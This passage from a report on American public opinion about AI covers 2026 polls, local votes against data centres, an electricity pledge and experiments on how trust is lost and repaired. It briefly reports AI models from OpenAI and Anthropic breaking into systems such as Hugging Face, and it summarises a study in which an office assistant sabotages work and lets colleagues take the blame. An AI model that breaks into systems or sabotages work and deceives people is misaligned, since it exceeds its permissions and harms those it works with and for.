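In the same poll, 73 per cent said it mattered more to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 per cent said it mattered more to stay ahead of other countries. A government might be able to avoid that choice, but the result suggests that the argument about China is much less persuasive to voters than to many companies and officials.

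An agreement policed by the companies themselves therefore depends on people whom most Americans distrust, and government backing would add an institution they trust no more. People may trust universities more. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Respondents had more confidence in universities and research institutions than in companies or governments to develop and use AI in the public's interest. In the 1986 survey on genetic engineering, Americans similarly ranked university scientists above companies. These results are a modest argument for auditors with academic ties, as long as companies don't choose the academics.

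### Opinion before and after the July breaches

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If the news had shaken the public, more people should have said afterwards that AI was moving too fast. In 2026, several pollsters asked about the speed of AI development.

| Poll | Dates | Too fast or too quickly | About right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% |
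| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63% | 24% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% |

The two YouGov polls are the most comparable because they appear to use the same question. YouGov asked it seven weeks before OpenAI's admission (YouGov, 2026) and again four days after. The two-point difference is too small to show a change in opinion. But the second poll came so soon that many people may not have heard the news or thought about it much.

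The table leaves out a higher figure from early May, when YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent thought AI development was moving too fast. YouGov worded the question differently, and its three answers add up to 100 per cent, so almost nobody was undecided. In the poll that began later that month, about one person in eight was undecided. The difference between 71 per cent in May and 63 per cent in July is therefore not evidence that the breaches reassured people.

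Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share who said so was 36 per cent in August and 39 per cent in September, which Lange reports as the highest so far. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the change between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

and the rise could be chance. Both polls also came after the breaches. The September figure may partly reflect them, but by then a researcher had publicly left Anthropic over the danger of human extinction, and the companies themselves were calling for a slowdown. In the September poll, 69 per cent said they had followed that news.

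No pollster repeated a question in a way that isolates the effect of the breaches. Pew's long-running question might have come closest, but Pew last asked it in June. The breaches may have made worried people more worried, or more willing to vote on the subject, without changing how many said AI was moving too fast, since most worried people already thought so.

### Why people use what they distrust

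Over the same period, Americans took up AI quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share using it every day in their personal lives rose from 14 per cent in April 2025 to 21 per cent that November, while the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 per cent. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who used chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly.

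Differences in use explain only part of the public's distrust of AI. People who use AI a lot think better of it, but they are still pessimistic overall. In figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 23 per cent of heavy users expected AI to affect the country positively over the next decade and 34 per cent negatively. Among light users, the figures were 15 and 47 per cent. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do, but in Pew's February survey they were also the most likely to think AI would be bad for society.

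People also use AI mostly for things where a mistake does little harm. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42 per cent of adults used chatbots to look things up, 20 per cent for medical advice and 10 per cent for emotional support. A bad recipe from a chatbot spoils one dinner, and the cook finds out the same evening, but nobody can check a promise about the safety of next year's model that way.

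Figures on AI use support Knowles and Richards's point that people are often subject to AI without having chosen it. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. NORC found that the share of people who never used AI at work fell from 58 to 45 per cent in seven months, and some of the new users must have started because a manager told them to.

Refusing to use AI also achieves very little. An accountant who fears that AI will destroy accounting jobs cannot save them by doing the books by hand, and may be the first to lose their job. So it makes sense for the accountant to use AI at work and vote to restrict it. In Pew's survey, 30 per cent of people said chatbots helped their own productivity and 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it, but far more people expected AI to be bad for society than expected it to be good. In Suchman's terms, AI has considerable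 pragmatic legitimacy but little moral legitimacy.

In an August 2026 survey by Just Capital, an American non-profit that studies what the public expects of companies, 72 per cent of daily AI users thought a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, against 55 per cent of all Americans. This contrasts with some research cited by Capasso and Umbrello, which suggests that users resist regulation. If they did, growing use would gradually make the industry politically safe. Daily users in the survey were also more worried about the drawbacks of a pause, with 46 per cent saying that more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem.

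According to Just Capital (2026), 54 per cent of daily users thought a pause would raise their trust in the companies that make AI, compared with 72 per cent who thought it would raise their trust in the models. People often misjudge what would change their minds, so these figures are better evidence that users accept caution than that a pause would increase their trust.

### Data centres on the ballot

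Data centres are the part of the AI industry most like a mine, because their neighbours can sometimes block them. In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted about two to one for restrictions on future data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the vote as the first of its kind. The city was already getting a $15 billion data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle. According to Ballotpedia, the campus would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear power stations produce.

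In June voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, banned data centres from the city, and only another vote can lift the ban. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* gives the result as 10,321 votes to 1,362.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They voted against the data centres on 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in favour of data centres.

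Not all of the measures were bans. The one on the ballot in Janesville, Wisconsin, would require the city to get voters' approval before allowing any project worth more than $450 million on undeveloped parts of an old industrial site. A developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre there. Someone could support the measure and still vote to approve the data centre later.

The results also exaggerate national opposition. A town usually holds such a vote because opponents have organised and demanded one, so towns that would welcome a data centre rarely appear in the count. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* cites a national poll from June in which 44 per cent of Americans opposed data centres, short of a majority. But it is local opponents who can stop a project, and 40 out of 41 is a very bad result even for towns selected this way.

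Voters objected mainly to things that affected them directly. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises pollution as well as bills, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years.

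In Texas the anger was also about public money. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres is on course to cost $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, said rural voters understood that the people closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers". James Talarico, who had promised to end the exemption, won a seat in the US Senate, and Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium on data centres, won the governorship. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, adds that Ohio voters unseated a senator linked to data centres. Many other issues influenced those elections, so the local measures are better evidence of what people think about data centres.

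### Companies' offers and the electricity pledge

The companies had expected the opposition. In January 2026 Microsoft promised the towns where it builds data centres that it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover its costs, put back more water than it took, and not ask for cuts in local property taxes. On 4 March seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build or buy the new power supply their data centres need and to pay for the power lines and other upgrades, even if they did not use the electricity.

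The pledge addresses a real grievance. An American utility normally recovers the cost of new equipment through its customers' bills. Suppose it spends $1 billion on lines and power plants for a data centre and divides the cost in proportion to the electricity each customer uses. If the data centre uses 30 per cent, the other customers pay $700 million for equipment they did not need. If it closes after five years, they pay nearly all of the remaining cost. They avoid both charges if the data centre's owner pays the full cost, however much electricity it uses.

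The pledge does less about the price of the electricity itself. When demand grows faster than supply, the wholesale price rises for every customer, including people hundreds of miles from the data centre. New power plants would prevent this if they opened in time, but a company that buys power from an existing plant may leave less for others. The pledge is also voluntary, like the accord that followed in September. State regulators decide what most utilities charge, so households can rely more on a rate those regulators have approved than on a pledge signed in Washington.

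Eight months later, voters rejected data centres in almost every place where they could vote on them. The pledge may have won over some voters, since nobody knows how they would have voted without it. But it did not cover tax breaks or land, and people whose bills had risen had little reason to believe it yet.

It also didn't give residents a say, although fair treatment had mattered to the mine's neighbours in Moffat and Zhang's study. A measure like Janesville's is a demand for power over the decision, which an offer of cheaper electricity doesn't meet. A company might do better to ask residents what they want before choosing a site, and to accept that they may refuse.

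### Which objections a safety agreement could meet

The accord and the earlier frameworks deal with dangerous models. They could answer some of the public's complaints, but other people would have to address the rest.

| Objection | Sign of how common it is | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could escape human control | About 8 in 10 want the government to make human control a priority | Developers, if outsiders can check what they do |
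| Jobs will disappear | 71% expect fewer jobs | Governments and employers |
| Personal information will be less safe | 71% expect this | Developers in part, and privacy law |
| Electricity bills will rise | A main complaint in the November votes | Utility regulators, with binding contracts |
| Data centres use water, make noise and pollute | A frequent local complaint | Local and environmental authorities |
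| Ordinary people have no say | Towns demanding votes on projects | Councils, legislatures and voters |

AI safety concerns the public as well as specialists. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about as many people want the government to make human control of AI a priority as want it to protect workers, and members of both parties largely agree. An agreement among developers that kept AI under control would give most Americans something they say they want.

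A safety agreement among developers would address only some people's main concern about AI. Just Capital asked supporters of a pause what they most wanted companies to fix during it. Privacy and security came first, with 21 per cent, followed by safety and loss of control with 20, the accuracy of AI's answers with 16 and jobs with 10. Even if accuracy counts as safety, an agreement would address the main concern of only 36 per cent, and supporters of a pause probably care about safety more than most people do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, worried most about losing his job to driverless lorries, which could happen sooner if those lorries become safer.

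An agreement on safety might also worsen the last complaint in the table. The companies that signed the accord are among those whose data centres people are voting against, and another private agreement about the future of AI could strengthen people's feeling that everything is decided elsewhere.

### Countries where more people trust AI

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In the United States and Italy, half of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 per cent in South Korea. Most South Koreans were equally concerned and excited, so they were more calm about AI than eager for it.

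The differences in trust are larger still. In the KPMG and Melbourne study, 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, polled five countries in late 2025 and found that 87 per cent of people in China trusted AI, as did 67 per cent in Brazil, 39 per cent in Germany and 32 per cent in the United States.

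Part of the gap may come from the polling itself. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, richer and better educated than the general population, and some people in China may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. But a gap of 55 points is too large to blame on sampling alone. People in fast-growing economies have seen new technology improve their lives more recently, and may expect AI to do the same.

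People may worry less about AI when they trust whoever regulates it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans and 22 per cent of Greeks, and Indians were also among the least worried about AI. Alternatively, people who feel optimistic about their country may think well of both its government and its technology, in which case a better regulator would not by itself make Americans less worried.

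Trust in AI also fell across the 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers surveyed both in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and about two years later. The share of people willing to rely on AI dropped from 52 to 43 per cent, and the share worried about it rose from 49 to 62 per cent.

High trust in AI also has little to do with how much developers disclose about safety. Edelman found that trust in AI was highest in China, whose developers got worse grades in the Future of Life Institute's index than the leading American developers.

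## What experiments show about losing and repairing trust

Polls show that most Americans distrust AI companies, but they cannot show what would change people's minds. Experiments are better at that, because researchers can randomly assign people to read about a failure, an apology or an inspection, and then compare their answers. The drawback is that many participants are students or online volunteers, who read about invented events and answer questions a few minutes later.

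### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust usually grows slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it. He and his colleagues showed 103 people 45 invented news items about the managers of a nuclear plant, 26 good and 19 bad. For example, one good item was that the plant kept careful records, and one bad item was that its records were poor. The archived data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), show that participants rated each item as though it were the only thing they had heard.

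Slovic reported how many people gave the most extreme answers, while *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) gives the averages. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07. The difference is large, but it depends partly on which events the researchers thought of, since nothing on the good list was as startling as staff being drunk on the job.

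White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, suspected that the kind of news mattered too. They sorted Slovic's items into single events, such as an accident, and policies, such as careful staff training. They then ran a new study of 36 people, using items written to make the distinction clearer.

| | Single events | Policies |
|---|---|---|
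| Slovic's data (maximum 7): good news raised trust by | 2.50 | 3.64 |
| Slovic's data: bad news lowered trust by | 5.10 | 4.35 |
| New study (maximum 3): good news raised trust by | 0.83 | 1.69 |
| New study: bad news lowered trust by | 1.55 | 1.68 |

In the new study, good and bad policies changed trust by almost the same amount. White and Eiser explain that people can learn from a policy how managers will behave on many occasions, but learn very little from a good event, such as a day without an accident. When they asked about drug companies, which people viewed more favourably than nuclear ones, good policies changed trust more than bad ones did.

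These results are mildly encouraging for developers, because a safety agreement is a policy and a break-in by an AI model is an event. But participants assumed that each policy was in force, whereas people who hear about the White House accord have to decide whether the companies will keep to it.

What people already believe also affects how they respond to news. For *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but mostly because so many participants already disliked the food. People with firm views, for or against, interpreted events to fit them. Among those in the middle, bad news still had more effect. If AI is similar, a scandal would most damage trust among the roughly four in ten Americans who told Pew in June that they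 were neither mainly worried nor mainly excited. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) used two surveys about nuclear power and food to examine whether people's existing trust persists when they hear something new.

Real events suggest that trust is sturdier than Slovic feared. Eiser surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident and again afterwards. Opposition grew only modestly, and people's earlier views still predicted their later ones well. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* reports that British trust in the people managing the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, then rose sharply by 2002. Slovic's asymmetry is not a general law, though it seems to hold for specific failures and for undecided people.

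### Admitting a mistake

Eiser and White describe an experiment that separates the effect of a failure from the effect of hiding it, which is not possible with Cruise's case. They presented 64 people with eight incidents at a nuclear plant. In each, the managers judged a situation to be safe or dangerous, were right or wrong, and either told the public or did not.

On a scale from −3 to +3, trust rose by an average of 0.22 when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. It fell by far the most when managers missed a real danger and hid it. It fell much less when they publicly admitted they had been wrong to ignore corrosion in a tank, even though the tank had leaked poison. Overall, whether the managers had judged correctly made no significant difference.

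Managers who shut the plant and warned the neighbours because of a faulty alarm gained slightly more trust than managers who gave a correct warning. An AI developer that stopped a release over a danger that proved imaginary might therefore gain trust by saying so. It probably could not do this often, and Eiser and White mention the boy who cried wolf.

Openness may also help before anything goes wrong. In a survey experiment with 393 student nurses, Conchie and Burns (2008, *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*) found that open communication about risks at work was important in building trust in the people who managed those risks.

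### Apology and denial

A company that has done something wrong may be tempted to deny it, and in some experiments denial works. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 business students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter said people at her last firm had reported that she filed a tax return understating a client's income. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax rules, and half that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

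An apology repaired trust better than a denial when people were accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when they were accused of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain that people judge a single act differently in the two cases. One home run shows that a batter can hit home runs, even if he strikes out next time, but someone who steals once is seen as a thief however many honest days follow. Admitting incompetence therefore does little damage to trust, and the promise to improve is believable, whereas admitting dishonesty does a lot of damage that a promise can do little to repair.

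The match between accusation and response accounted for roughly 19 per cent of the variation in how honest the students thought she was, but only about 4 per cent of the variation in whether they would hire her. Neither response fully restored the trust that a separate group had shown before hearing the accusation.

Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, tested trust in a company instead of a person. At Lund University in Sweden, 282 students read news stories about an invented energy firm suspected of bribing foreign officials. The evidence was weak in one version, while in the other a hidden camera had filmed an official taking money from one of the firm's executives.

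| Rating of the firm, from 1 to 7 | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, weak evidence | 2.44 | 3.59 |
| Integrity, strong evidence | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Willingness to trust it, weak evidence | 2.42 | 3.14 |
| Willingness to trust it, strong evidence | 2.46 | 2.61 |

Fuoli and colleagues had expected the film to make denial backfire, but it only made denial less useful. With strong evidence, the small difference in willingness to trust the firm could be due to chance. Every score in the table is below the middle of the scale, so the firm that denied everything was still distrusted, just less. The students rated the strong evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, which left room for doubt.

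### When the evidence comes out

A denial protects trust only while guilt is in doubt. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues told 444 students that an official investigation had either found the accountant guilty or cleared her. Students who were told she was guilty generally trusted her less if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologised.

Outside a laboratory, a denial also gives people a reason to look for evidence. Journalists keep asking, employees talk, and regulators can demand records. Fuoli and colleagues measured opinion within minutes and say their results do not show whether denial works in the long run. For an AI company, someone else may have the evidence from the start, as Hugging Face did with its own records of the July attack.

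In the second experiment, when the investigation found that the accountant had cheated on purpose, most of the students' ratings of her were hardly lower if she had lied about it than if she had confessed at once. Kim and colleagues warn that this gives guilty people too little reason to be honest. If the public reacts to companies in the same way, loss of reputation alone will not deter a cover-up, which strengthens the case for legal penalties.

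The experiments also show why companies care so much about how others describe a failure. The accountant's tax return was the same in both versions, and only the explanation changed. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as more an operational failure than an alignment one, which made them a matter of competence. That may have been its honest view, but an apology also works best when a failure is described that way. A company that abandons a safety promise has a harder time repairing trust, because people are more likely to see the broken promise as a matter of integrity.

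Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that refusing to comment combines the faults of an apology and a denial. Like an apology, it does not dispute guilt, and like a denial, it does not promise improvement. They based this on two laboratory studies with participants from two countries.

### Apologies from machines

Recent experiments with robots and chatbots find that apologies help but do not undo the damage. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot that first succeeded at delivering materials and then failed. Their trust score fell from 76.5 to 57.0. After the robot apologised and showed a sad face it rose to 65.6, so the apology recovered

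(65.6 − 57.0) ÷ (76.5 − 57.0) = 0.44, or 44 per cent of the loss.

In a second task, the apology recovered 38 per cent. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people using chatbots generally preferred apologies that explained the error. They agreed much less about what a chatbot should say after inventing a fact, perhaps because people rarely make that sort of mistake.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes work by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, who tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations after a robot had failed several times. None of them restored trust to its original level. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) both report earlier findings that trust fell further when a robot promised to do better and failed again than when it had responded more modestly or not at all.

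A company abandoning a safety policy is very different from a robot dropping a box, but the result about promises probably applies to companies too, since people have more reason to resent a broken promise from someone who could have kept it. Developers who sign an ambitious agreement and then fail to meet its terms could end up less trusted than if they had signed nothing.

### Blaming all AI for one system

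Experiments suggest that when one AI system behaves badly, people think worse of others too, much as investors marked down other chemical firms after one firm's accident. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked 720 Americans to read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded harmful software to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got the blame for the delays. In the other, it did its job normally. People who read about the sabotage thought worse of the assistant and of assistants of the same kind in general. This happened about equally for chatbots and humans.

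In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". One AI's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but a human's misconduct had no such effect on opinions of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. Participants may also have been less likely to generalize about humans because they were human themselves and knew many people who would never sabotage an office.

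Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Chiara Longoni and others on mistakes in government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 participants. An AI's mistake made people doubt other AIs more than a human official's mistake made them doubt other officials. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones.

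Spillover has limits, however. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. The technician's failure lowered their trust in the technician but did not detectably lower their trust in the AI. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), people encountered repeated errors in a driverless car's explanations of its driving. Afterwards they felt they understood such cars less, but their trust in the cars was otherwise about the same.

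These studies treat AI as one category, so they don't directly test whether a failure at OpenAI would reduce trust in Google. Slovic's nuclear study comes closer. One of its bad items, an accident at a plant in another state, lowered trust in the managers of the local plant, though less than most of the others did. In a 2006 marketing study, Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found that a brand's scandal spread to a competitor when people thought the two were similar. Denying any wrongdoing helped the competitor if people already suspected it, but made them suspicious if they didn't. An AI company should therefore be careful about claiming that a rival's accident could never happen to it.

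### Telling people that experts agree

Visible conflict can make a danger seem larger. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave people invented news stories about a local hazard. In two of their three experiments, readers thought the risk was greater when the story described an angry and distrustful public meeting. This might suggest that agreement makes a danger seem smaller.

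The best evidence on how people respond to expert agreement comes from studies of climate change and genetically modified food. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments that told people how many scientists agreed about a disputed subject. The message raised people's estimate of the agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the scientists' conclusion by only 0.12. With an effect of 0.12, a randomly chosen person who saw the message would be more convinced than one who did not about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

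Other studies have not supported some of the earlier findings. American experiments had found that hearing about the scientific consensus on climate change also increased support for public action. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues repeated the test with 10,527 people in 27 countries and found no direct effect on support for public action. John Kerr and Marc Wilson followed a group of people over time and found that those who thought scientists agreed were no more likely to become convinced of climate change later.

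A message about agreement can still change what people do. In a Czech study of 2,101 people, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told some participants that about 90 per cent of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. Many participants had thought that only half did. The vaccination rate was about four percentage points higher among those who were told, and the difference lasted for the nine months of the study.

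AI developers cannot easily use this method. The Czech doctors had little to gain from the vaccine and the message corrected a real misunderstanding, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous the technology is. Agreement among companies also differs from agreement among scientists because, as Eiser and White point out, people expect a company to be biased towards an activity it profits from. Six companies agreeing that their precautions are adequate may therefore be no more persuasive than one company saying so.

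### Promises, audits and laws

In Slovic's study, the good news that raised trust most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. News of a government inspector on the site also had a relatively large effect. Five years without a problem had less effect, and a report that the plant was following regulations had hardly any. In the British survey on modified food, Poortinga and Pidgeon found that trust in regulation depended especially on labelling the food, consulting the public, making companies pay for any damage and having a test that could detect modified ingredients. All of these would let outsiders check, decide or claim compensation.

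There is some evidence that certification increases trust in AI too. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in 2023 and found that a certification label increased their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. Simply calling an AI trustworthy had less effect in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), which described a car's AI as "trustworthy" to some of its 480 participants and as "reliable" to the rest. Confidence in driving with it was 3.42 in the first group and 3.50 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

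Knowles and Richards suggest why outside power might matter more than a company's assurances. People can't check every AI system they encounter, so they judge the rules behind these systems and the bodies that enforce them, much as a patient trusts an unfamiliar doctor because hospitals and licensing bodies vet doctors. If people see rule-breakers go unpunished, the rules no longer give them a reason to trust. This is a theory, not an experimental result, but it fits Slovic's finding about the local board.

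Reform by a profession may not be enough to restore trust. In experiments published in 2018 and 2020, researchers told members of the public that many psychology experiments had not produced the same results when repeated, and told some of them about the field's new, more open methods as well. People who heard about the reforms trusted psychology no more than people who heard only about the failures. The descriptions were short, which may be part of the reason.

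None of these studies directly compares a promise, an audit and a law. A fair test would randomly assign people to four groups and describe the same AI developer to each. The first group would hear only about the company's products. The second would also hear that it had promised to run certain safety tests, the third that an outside auditor had confirmed the tests, and the fourth that a regulator could stop a release if the company failed them. The researchers would then tell everyone about an accident, ask how much they trusted the company, and ask again several months later.

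An agreement among companies can weaken demands for a law even if it does not make people trust the companies. In experiments that Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz reported in 2019, American voters, environmental activists and government officials became less supportive of strict regulation when they heard that firms had adopted modest voluntary measures to protect the environment. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.
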